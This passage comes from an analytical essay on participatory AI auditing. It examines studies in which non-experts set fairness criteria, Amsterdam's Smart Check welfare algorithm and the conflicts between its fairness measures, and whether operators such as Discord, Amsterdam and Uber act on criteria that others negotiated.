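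In 81.5% of cases, people named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they found only about half of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually spotted risks related to race and national origin, but identified age in 43% of the cases where the researchers expected it, and parental status in 29%. A negotiation that relied on such a panel could easily leave out older people and parents, even if everyone meant well.

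Jackson and colleagues found that participants' risk ratings rose with the researchers' ratings of how severe the harm could be, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each step in severity. The two groups disagreed sharply about software that evaluates teaching materials. The researchers gave it the lowest severity score, 1, while the participants gave it an average risk of 4.0, slightly above their score for a system that allocates housing. The participants weren't obviously wrong, since poor teaching materials can affect a whole school system.

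Jackson and colleagues report a gap between noticing bias against a group and prioritizing that group. Participants mentioned veterans and parents relatively often as groups the systems might harm, but chose them less often as the group to put first. They mentioned poorer people less often but chose them more often. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard to turn awareness of bias into design choices.

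The evidence for this gap is weak. It rests on standardised residuals, which measure how far each count differs from the count expected if both questions had drawn the same mix of answers. Statisticians usually treat a residual of about 2 or more as notable, and the largest here was 1.52. The questions also differed, because people could name several groups at risk but had to say which mattered most. Someone who thinks a system might harm both veterans and poor people can choose to put poor people first, and that choice isn't necessarily a failure.

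The gap matters for negotiation even if it has a harmless explanation. When Guba and Lincoln's circles rank their disputes, a group that everyone mentions but nobody ranks first may never get a criterion.

General principles won't settle the ranking either. Although 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, 49.5% also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. An auditor can't apply both answers in the same audit. People may need to consider a particular system and a particular decision before their views are definite enough to test.

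### Help with measurement

The UK's PHAWM project (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) tries to help people without AI training audit AI systems. The University of Glasgow leads the project, which began in May 2024 with £3.5 million in funding. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and ten co-authors, 2026) describes workshops in which people without AI expertise considered how to audit two systems.

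The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes a study involving two AI systems and 17 participants, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. One system, SPARRA, predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the coming year. The other, a prototype, analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

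The participants easily found potential problems, including some that the developers didn't seem to have considered. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues say that some of the impacts participants raised were missing from existing lists of AI harms. Participants found measuring the impacts much harder. They felt daunted and struggled on their own, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics. This fits the credit study, where everyone was given something to start from.

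Participants also asked the researchers, who had concentrated on risks and harms, to include benefits in the audit. Some impacts seemed too ambiguous for a pass or a fail, so participants suggested a third option. That would let an audit report unclear results honestly, but an operator could also use it to avoid recording a fail. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which results count as ambiguous and what the operator must do about them.

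In February 2026 the project released a free tool for audits of this kind. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), the person or organisation starting the audit describes the system in plain language and invites people to take part. The tool then guides each participant in identifying impacts, creating metrics and assessing the system. The system passes or fails on the criteria each participant has set. Whoever started the audit collects the results and decides what to do.

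This gives participants the help with metrics that Guba and Lincoln left out, but it does much less to limit the operator's power. An operator that starts the audit can still choose who takes part and ignore the results. Di Campli San Vito (2025) describes the project as covering audits that people carry out individually or collectively, but the university's four stages don't include a step for resolving disagreements when one participant passes a system and another fails it.

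### When a system looks too good to question

People can only write a criterion for a failure they suspect. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 people compared Wikipedia search results from an older program that matches keywords and a neural model better at judging what a query means. For the query "famous doctor", the neural model scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, and the keyword program scored 0.09.

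The participants discussed what makes search results good, including relevance, fairness and transparency, and described harms that an ordinary relevance test would miss. But when the researchers gave them a deliberately manipulated ranking, the participants did not notice the manipulations, apparently because they already trusted the more convincing model. This is a problem for participatory audits of modern systems, which are often most convincing when they are wrong.

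A lack of AI training makes it harder for people to detect failures than to write criteria. A searcher who has never heard of keyword stuffing, which means loading a page with search terms to raise its ranking, can still say that a page should not rise because its owner has manipulated the system. A specialist can turn that into a test by adding such terms to some pages and measuring how far they climb. But she has to tell the group that this manipulation is possible, which influences the criterion. In the workshops, people asked to see the whole system, including the document collection and how the model ranks it, so they seem to have realised that the results alone were not enough.

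### Criteria that no expert had on a card

The opposite risk is that experts offer only the measures they know. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu in Hawaiʻi, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one of the study's examples, ChatGPT said that Hawaiians first welcomed Captain James Cook and that tensions then grew until his death in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

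That answer might pass an accuracy test because it is broadly true. The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic text. Many auditing tools have similar features, but for the educators, identifying a source meant tracing its genealogy, including where the knowledge came from and how it was handed down, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture.

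This describes what the educators want from a tool, but they did not set a pass mark. An auditor could make the criterion testable by taking 100 answers about Hawaiian history and counting how many name a source whose lineage she can follow. People who know the tradition would have to judge whether each lineage was sound, so the community would need to help measure the criterion as well as set it. Zhao and colleagues warn that the particular harms and designs may not apply elsewhere. The lesson that applies elsewhere is that a menu of standard metrics, however well explained, would probably not have included this criterion.

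### How far the facilitators shaped the answers

In all five studies, people worked within choices that researchers had already made.

| Study | What participants decided | What researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Whom to protect, the metric and the threshold | The topic of fairness, the model, the data and the eight example metrics |
| Jackson and colleagues | Who was at risk and whom to put first | The systems, the list of groups and a set of sample answers |
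| Di Campli San Vito and colleagues | Which impacts mattered and, with help, how to measure them | The two systems, the prompts and the example metrics |
| Rezk and colleagues | What good results are like and what harm bad ones do | The search system, the tasks and the manipulated ranking |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which misrepresentations mattered and what a tool should do about them | The focus on generative AI in schools |

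The credit study shows how easily the information given to participants can affect the criteria they write. Its participants defined fairness largely through the facts the model used, and Luo and colleagues treat this as a finding about how people think. But the researchers had just shown them those facts, the weights and the list of protected characteristics. People who had started from their experience of being refused a loan might have asked for an explanation, a right of appeal or a lower interest rate, but the software had no option for any of these.

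The cards also influenced the criteria. Of the 47 criteria, 23 consisted entirely of metrics from the cards, alone or in combination. Luo and colleagues say pilot feedback suggested that the cards helped people understand without changing what they wanted. This claim is hard to assess because they did not compare participants who saw the cards with others who didn't. Jackson's participants had an even stronger hint because they were given sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker who cares about housing and jobs. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered people towards social equity.

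Facilitators also translate participants' criteria into formal terms, and they can make mistakes. The credit software could not express 13 of the 47 criteria, so researchers helped to structure them and wrote the code. The text of one published criterion compares foreign workers with other applicants on loans lasting "within one year", but its formula covers loans of up to 24 months. This may be just an error in the write-up. In a real audit, the tester would use the formula, and the person who had asked for one year might never find out.

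The scoring also translated participants' criteria, though less visibly. P16's criterion contained five rules: credit history and savings must count, gender and age must not, and credit history must count most. As a formula, it requires all five. But the software scored such criteria by the percentage of rules the model satisfied, so the ban on using gender could count for no more than the rule about savings, which P16 might not have expected. A model that used gender but satisfied the other four rules would score 80%, and it would pass if the participant had set a tolerance of 25%.

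The software also showed people whether the model passed, partly so that they could adjust their criteria. This was harmless in the study because nobody gained from the verdict. If the system's operator took part, the parties could fit the criteria to the results, so they would have to practise on data separate from the audit data.

Facilitation can still be legitimate. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025) of the PHAWM project warn that an audit method can entrench existing power when its designers present it as absolute. Their own method shows how hard it is to be neutral. It avoids the word "harm" as too subjective and asks people to describe an "event" with a likelihood, a size and a good or bad effect. This lets people report benefits, but it also turns an accusation into an entry on a form, as Detroit's council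 arguably did with Tawana Petty's.

To measure the facilitators' influence, a study could give the same plain statement to two of them separately and compare their formulas. If the formulas often differed, the facilitator would be the real author of many criteria. None of the five studies reports such a check. Until someone runs one, a reasonable precaution is to let participants try a finished formula on a few made-up cases, including some that they think should fail.

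### Who volunteered

Even with good help, the task was fairly demanding. The credit participants rated its mental demand at almost 12 out of 21 on average. Their overall workload rating was only 7, but that average includes physical effort, which is low for someone sitting at a screen. The participants scored 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts, which they took right after the researchers explained those concepts. The city would need 114 hours to give each of the 72 people in its chatbot circles 95 minutes of individual help before anyone negotiated.

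Most of the people who managed to write testable criteria were well educated. Eleven of the 18 had a master's degree, and six came from computing or hardware, though none had worked in AI. The four without a degree found the work no harder than the rest did (6.6 against 7.1 on the workload scale), which is hopeful, but the group is very small. In the search workshops, most participants were students or university staff, and all had expressed an interest in the topic. Jackson and colleagues recruited online and removed anyone who wrongly answered either of two questions about a short video on AI bias.

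These are sensible ways to recruit for a first experiment, but they leave out many of the people a benefits system affects most, such as claimants who read with difficulty or don't speak English. The studies also aren't fully independent of one another. Simone Stumpf, who leads PHAWM, co-wrote the credit study, and Di Campli San Vito worked on both the PHAWM and the search workshops.

Small groups can also miss concerns entirely. If only one in 20 decision subjects has a particular concern, a random group of 18 has about a 40% chance of including no one who would raise it. Matching the group to the population by age or income might not help much. Jackson and colleagues found that about 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from stable differences between individuals, but neither demographics nor the personal values they measured reliably predicted who would see more risk.

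The largest unknown is how people behave when the outcome matters to them. The credit study was the only one of the five studies to produce thresholds, but nobody's loan depended on the result and no lender argued for a looser limit.

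## Can parties with opposed interests agree? Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Welfare claimants in Amsterdam had much more at stake than the volunteers in those studies. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation, and it later presented the plan to an advisory council that included people living on welfare. The city and the council agreed on some changes but not on whether to go ahead. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

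### What the city was trying to do

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator, who may ask for bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted an algorithm to do the first screening. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, it aimed to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers.

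Claimants shared some of these aims. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Claimants and the city could still disagree about how many needless investigations these benefits justified.

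The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam therefore had good reason to be careful, and it chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. The final version used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city explains that one employee would then decide whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit.

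The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The audit had the same weakness, because it counted an application as a false positive when an employee judged that it had not needed investigating. A biased employee could therefore distort the error rates as well as the model.

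### What the Participation Council won

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, made up of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled wanting to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

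In response to the council's feedback, the city reduced the number of variables in the model and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that members thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city would be processing too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

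The city fixed the complaint about age by deleting a variable and carried on, but it could not fix the other complaints that way. It could fairly have replied that Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% figure understated what there was to find. But that would not have answered the complaint about democratic control. Members of the elected city council did not hear about the pilot until March 2023, the month it was supposed to start. Council member Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party concluded that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

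### Bias removed, then reversed

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers too, which the Pulitzer Center notes is rare, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

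To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that did not need investigating, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between faulty applications and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

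The city chose that criterion because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. However, Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting might also leave bias against combinations of groups, such as migrant women. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 non-Dutch men and 20 non-Dutch women. That is 15% of men, 15% of women, 15% of Dutch applicants and 15% of non-Dutch applicants, so an auditor who checks gender and nationality separately will find no difference. Yet the model wrongly flags non-Dutch women twice as often as non-Dutch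 men.

### What the live pilot showed

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Sources differ on the dates. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The Pulitzer Center reports March as the planned start.

Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. This difference affects how much anyone can conclude from the results. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. The city says the model appeared to do better than the old method and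 produced fewer false positives.

The journalists' version seems better supported, because they published their data and explained their analysis. But they relied on totals the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Far fewer live applications needed investigating than cases in the training data, so the journalists suspect that the 0.56 cut-off was too low for live use. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but it might not have removed the bias.

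That bias had now reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city's account calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which could well be right about gender. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. Even if the model had no bias, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The city would have needed roughly 4,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

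In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted to test for about 12 more months. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot was stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty", and the city council endorsed the decision the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.

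No pilot could have met that condition, because no sample can rule out discrimination with certainty. The city had chosen a metric but had no workable threshold. If the parties had agreed beforehand on the largest acceptable gap and the number of applications needed to check it, the pilot could have produced a pass or fail.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, before reweighting.

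| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant than when it flagged a non-Dutch one.

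The table also reveals how many applications in each group needed investigating. The second row and the false positive rate both count the wrongly flagged applicants, so dividing the second row by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were in order:

Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% in order, so 47% needed investigating

Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% in order, so 60% needed investigating

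Suppose the city meets its criterion exactly by wrongly flagging 15% of each group. Applications were in order for 53% of Dutch applicants and 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants, so the false positive rates are 15/53, or about 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15/40.3, or about 37%, for non-Dutch applicants. An applicant whose application is in order is still much more likely to be investigated needlessly if she isn't Dutch.

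If the city equalised the false positive rates instead, the wrongly flagged shares would differ, as they did in the two invented neighbourhoods, and the city would fail its own criterion.

Two equations determine which measures can be equal together:

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × share in order

wrongly flagged share = false discovery rate × share flagged

If the groups differ in the share of applications that are in order, and the model wrongly flags at least some people in each group, the possibilities are as follows.

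| Measures the city wants to equalise | Possible? | What must then differ |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of share flagged, wrongly flagged share and false discovery rate | Yes, and the third becomes equal too | False positive rate |
| False positive rate and share flagged | Yes | Wrongly flagged share and false discovery rate |
| False positive rate and false discovery rate | Yes | Wrongly flagged share and share flagged |
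| False positive rate and wrongly flagged share | No | |

"Possible" here means only that the numbers are arithmetically consistent. A real model may be unable to reach them without getting worse at finding faulty applications in one of the groups.

The equations rule out equality on all four measures, but they allow improvement on several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. If the city had randomly cancelled 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would have fallen to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. The gap in the share flagged would have shrunk from 18 points to under 7, and the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 8. The false discovery rates would not have changed.

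This would also lead the city to miss about eight more faulty applications for every 100 non-Dutch applicants, and it would mean treating people differently because of their nationality. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists nationality as a legally protected characteristic and defines unequal treatment on such a ground as direct discrimination unless there is an objective justification.

### A disagreement that bargaining can settle

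The parties in Amsterdam had reasons to prefer different measures. The city rejected the false discovery rate, which investigators would naturally prefer, as too narrowly focused on efficiency. A non-Dutch applicant whose application needed no correction would probably prefer equal false positive rates, while someone worried about the effect on migrants as a group might accept the city's choice.

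No calculation can show which of them is right, but they could reach a compromise. With the proportions above, the city might wrongly flag 15% of Dutch and 13% of non-Dutch applicants, with false positive rates of about 28% and 32%. Both gaps are small. The parties could agree to allow a gap of up to 3 percentage points in the wrongly flagged share and 5 in the false positive rate, and an auditor could test both limits. Each side would give up some of the equality it wanted, and the city might find fewer faulty applications.

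They would need figures from the right population, though. Shares of 47% and 60% look like the training data, where more than half the cases needed investigating, and not like ordinary applications. If only 3% of Dutch and 5% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, wrongly flagging 15% of all applications in each group would give false positive rates of 15.5% and 15.8%, so the dispute between those two measures would hardly matter. The false discovery rates could still differ noticeably. If the model caught half of the faulty applications in each group, they would be about 91% for Dutch and 86% for non-Dutch applicants. Claimants and investigators shown only the training figures might spend weeks arguing over a conflict that almost disappears among ordinary applications, and overlook that about nine flags in ten would be wrong.

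An agreement on gaps would also leave out a lot. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied fairness measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she explains that these measures can show the size of a difference but not whether it is justified, which population to compare with, or what happens to the people who lose out. The Amsterdam negotiators would have had to ask whether 60% of non-Dutch cases needed investigating or whether past caseworkers had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch people.

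There is some evidence that organisations with different interests can agree on matters like these. Nearly 30 organisations, including government bodies, NGOs and universities, jointly wrote a Dutch guideline on using fairness methods in profiling algorithms. The guideline isn't binding, and the organisations could agree on how to profile people properly without conceding that a particular city should do it.

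### A disagreement that no metric can settle

The Participation Council's final request was for the city to stop, which no choice of metric could have satisfied. Even with equal error rates for every group, Smart Check would still have scored every applicant's personal data to find a small number of faulty applications.

The argument for a right to refuse a system applies here. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that Amnesty wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms immediately, ahead of a legal ban. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that such systems have systematically led to human rights violations in policing, social security and migration. Weerts has some sympathy with this view but thinks profiling should be possible in some cases if an organisation does it properly. A better fairness measure would not resolve this disagreement, because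 Amnesty is not asking for one.

Discussion can still narrow a disagreement of this kind. The council called Smart Check disproportionate, and whether a measure is proportionate depends partly on what it achieves. Some members might have reconsidered if shown that the algorithm spared hundreds of people a needless investigation, and the city should have worried if the evidence showed that it spared nobody. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) argues in Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) that good predictions do not automatically lead to better results for society, and that an evaluation should therefore cover the algorithm, the human decisions and the interventions together.

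The parties could also have discussed alternatives. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more staff for personal contact with residents. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Claimants and officials might have agreed more easily on such proposals than on error rates.

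De Koning doubts that any version of Smart Check would have won the council's support. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that members feared another scandal. Van der Vliet partly supports him, recalling that members distrusted the project from the start and that everyone opposed it. But she also asked whether it would help or harm her, which suggests that at least one member was willing to weigh the benefits. Fear of another scandal was also reasonable so soon after the childcare affair. We can't tell from the record whether the council would have refused every offer, because the city never offered it a say in whether the pilot went ahead.

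### Back to the caseworkers

After the city cancelled Smart Check, caseworkers kept screening applications by hand. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the groups that also did worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

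Their objection is a good one, and van der Vliet accepts part of it. She said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She did not see this as a reason to automate it, but stopping the algorithm did nothing for the women whom caseworkers wrongly flagged. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

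In December 2023, weeks after the cancellation, the city council passed a motion asking, among other things, how the city prevents bias in handling welfare applications. A draft reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, lists these safeguards: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. These may help, but none of them measures how often caseworkers wrongly flag each group. The Smart Check analysis had measured this, but the draft mentions it only in a note about possibly adding a reference.

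A negotiated criterion could have covered the screening process whether caseworkers or a model carried it out. If claimants and officials had agreed on a maximum gap in wrongful investigations, the city could have applied it to caseworkers in 2022, to the model in 2023 and to caseworkers again afterwards. After stopping the pilot, the city would then still have had a failing process to fix, whereas in practice it could treat the matter as closed.

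### Why this was consultation

Smart Check is weak evidence against constructivist evaluation because the city did not use that method. The Participation Council gave advice, and the city decided what to do with it. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tells staff to explain the scope of participation from the start and warns that some decisions will not follow citizens' recommendations. This is an honest description of consultation, but Guba and Lincoln's method would also have required the city to share power over the verdict.

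The city also held none of the circles the method calls for. Its staff presented a plan, answered questions and waited for the council's advice. The city chose the fairness measure itself. There is no sign that investigators and claimants met to decide which errors mattered most, or that anyone looked for past applicants whom the city had wrongly investigated.

Guba and Lincoln expect new information to narrow disagreements, but the council withdrew in March 2022, before the city's analysts ran the initial model in May. Its members therefore never bargained over the findings that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often. Either result might have changed what they asked for. The city discontinued the council in 2024, so the same group could not take up the question again.

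## Do operators act on criteria that others negotiated?

Amsterdam asked its Participation Council about Smart Check but was free to ignore the answer. Some other operators had to hand over data, and a few could not go ahead until a board that included affected people had voted. If the critics of powerless participation are right, these formal duties should affect whether operators act on negotiated criteria more than how well anyone runs the meetings. The duties should matter little if negotiation works because good arguments persuade people.

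### Participation by invitation

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, has co-written a guide to involving the public in AI development. It tried the guide with two operators that had agreed to take part, the chat platform Discord and the city of Amsterdam.

Discord wanted advice on building models that detect bullying and harassment, especially among teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes consultations held from June 2024 to February 2025 with digital rights experts, advocates from outside the West, content moderation specialists and young people. Two foundations paid for ECNL's time, and Discord covered travel, venues and payments to participants.

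In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord reports hearing that teenagers' slang changes weekly, that sarcasm can reverse a message's meaning, and that what sounds like abuse to an outsider may be how a team bonds. Someone could have turned this into a criterion, for example that the model may flag no more than 2% of messages that the recipients consider banter, on a test set that Discord renews every month. Neither Discord nor ECNL reports such a criterion. Discord says it is "actively reviewing these findings" and names no model or threshold that it changed. ECNL says its input influenced several product areas, but doesn't say how.

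ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) attributes much of the pilot's success to support from Discord's chief legal officer and senior director of policy. Their support may explain why engineers came to the meetings, but it doesn't show that the engineers built anything differently. ECNL could only make recommendations, and it says the pilot was "never intended as an audit", so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one. Still, the pilot gives no evidence that a company will act on criteria it didn't write.

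Amsterdam wanted to use a bicycle with cameras to find containers, scaffolding and portable toilets left near old bridges and quay walls that could collapse under heavy objects. According to ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025), 862 people answered a survey, about 40 joined a focus group, and 15 sat on a panel chosen to include both supporters and critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for this consultation. Its tender required the AI supplier to allow for participants' input, but not to meet any criterion they set.

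The City of Amsterdam (2024) reports that the design sessions considered four options for storing data, from keeping many images to recording only locations. ECNL says the city then changed its data retention rules, the bike's appearance, and the times, places and frequency of scanning. Staff also told participants when they could not meet a request and explained why. Residents' concerns went to the city's board as part of its decision-making, so the board at least had to see them.

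This is better evidence than Discord's, although both accounts come from organisations that ran the pilot, and neither gives the retention period before and after. The Algorithm Register's *Object Recognition Public Space* separately confirms that the city deletes images that lead to no report within 24 hours, but it doesn't say whether residents influenced that rule.

The city doesn't mention residents either when it explains what share of people its software should blur in the images, which is probably the number that matters most to passers-by. The software blurred about 95% of people close to the camera and 92% of those further away. The city considered 95% good enough for the pilot and hoped to reach 99%. If the bike photographed 10,000 people at close range, the software would miss 500 of them at 95% and 100 at 99%. The city says that most of the people it misses are unrecognisable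 anyway, for instance because they are half hidden by a tree. That defence is reasonable, and an auditor could check it. But most survey respondents thought it important to make people unrecognisable, and none of the accounts shows the panel choosing the percentage.

The panel also had less say over the project than the city had first suggested. The project's early description, openresearch.amsterdam's *Ethical data collection public space*, said that residents would "co-determine" the solutions. The later participation plan, as summarised in openresearch.amsterdam's *Defining the "space for participation" in your AI project*, was mainly about how the city should use image recognition. ECNL praises the team for letting focus group members ask whether the bike should exist at all, but nothing suggests that they could have stopped the project.

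### What developers can use

An operator may ignore complaints because its engineers can't tell what to do with them. *WeAudit* examined this with 45 students at an American university, who tested the image generator Stable Diffusion on their own for 40 minutes and could then discuss their findings on a forum. They reported each problem on a form with questions about what they had seen, why it was harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like once fixed.

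The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the output of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were much better in quality. A comparison like this is close to a metric, since a tester could generate 500 images for each prompt and have people rate them without knowing which prompt produced them.

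Eight of the ten industry practitioners who read the reports said they appreciated the answers about who was harmed and why. One liked a box that reporters could tick if the report was relevant to their own identity, because it would give the report more weight. Some wanted a severity scale, and several worried about making sense of large numbers of reports. Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the form had no question about how someone would use the images.

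However, making reports convenient for developers can filter out important complaints. The crowdworkers who verified the reports had to say whether they understood why each reporter saw a harm. The whole research team understood a few reports that most of the crowdworkers did not, and the researchers suspect that these came from members of minorities who were underrepresented among the crowdworkers. A company that kept only the reports a majority understood would lose some of the complaints it most needed outsiders to find.

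Several practitioners said they would prioritize problems that surprised other users, and one explained that surprise predicts what will happen if someone posts the images on Twitter. So bad publicity may lead a company to act even when nothing obliges it to. But harms that are familiar or don't shock outsiders would have to wait. The practitioners were also only imagining how they would use the reports. None had to fix anything, and *WeAudit* acknowledges that such tools leave the decision to act with the developer.

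### Audits without the operator's consent

Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, audits systems without waiting to be invited. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum set out a nine-step method in which affected people help choose the system, the research questions and how to collect evidence. Auditors without access to the system can compare its output with real outcomes, send it test cases, or ask users to donate their data.

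In practice, the affected people in the examples from *Community-led AI Audits* seem to have had smaller roles. For an audit of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, a prisoners' rights group helped with the method and the interviews, and inmates described their experiences. For an audit of a Zurich insurance tool that estimates age, smoking and body mass from a face, an association for people with Down syndrome recruited members to donate data. The participants supplied evidence that outsiders couldn't easily have obtained, but the paper doesn't describe them setting a pass mark.

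It also says almost nothing about what the operators did next. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, a shorter account of this method, explains that the findings go to campaigns, regulators and possibly courts. The operator is the target of the audit rather than its client, which protects the auditors from capture but means they depend on others to enforce the result.

Uber's drivers in the UK carried out a much more detailed audit. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. European and British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, so the researchers could pool the records of 258 drivers and analyse over 1.5 million trips without Uber's permission.

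Drivers helped choose the metrics, and a session with 15 of them showed why this mattered. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's view in 2021. In the session, drivers called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

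| Average pay per hour, before drivers' costs | Uber's definition | Tribunal's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | £29.46 | £15.98 |
| Year before dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £22.20 |
| Year after dynamic pricing | £35.91 | £19.06 |
| Fall | 3% | 14% |

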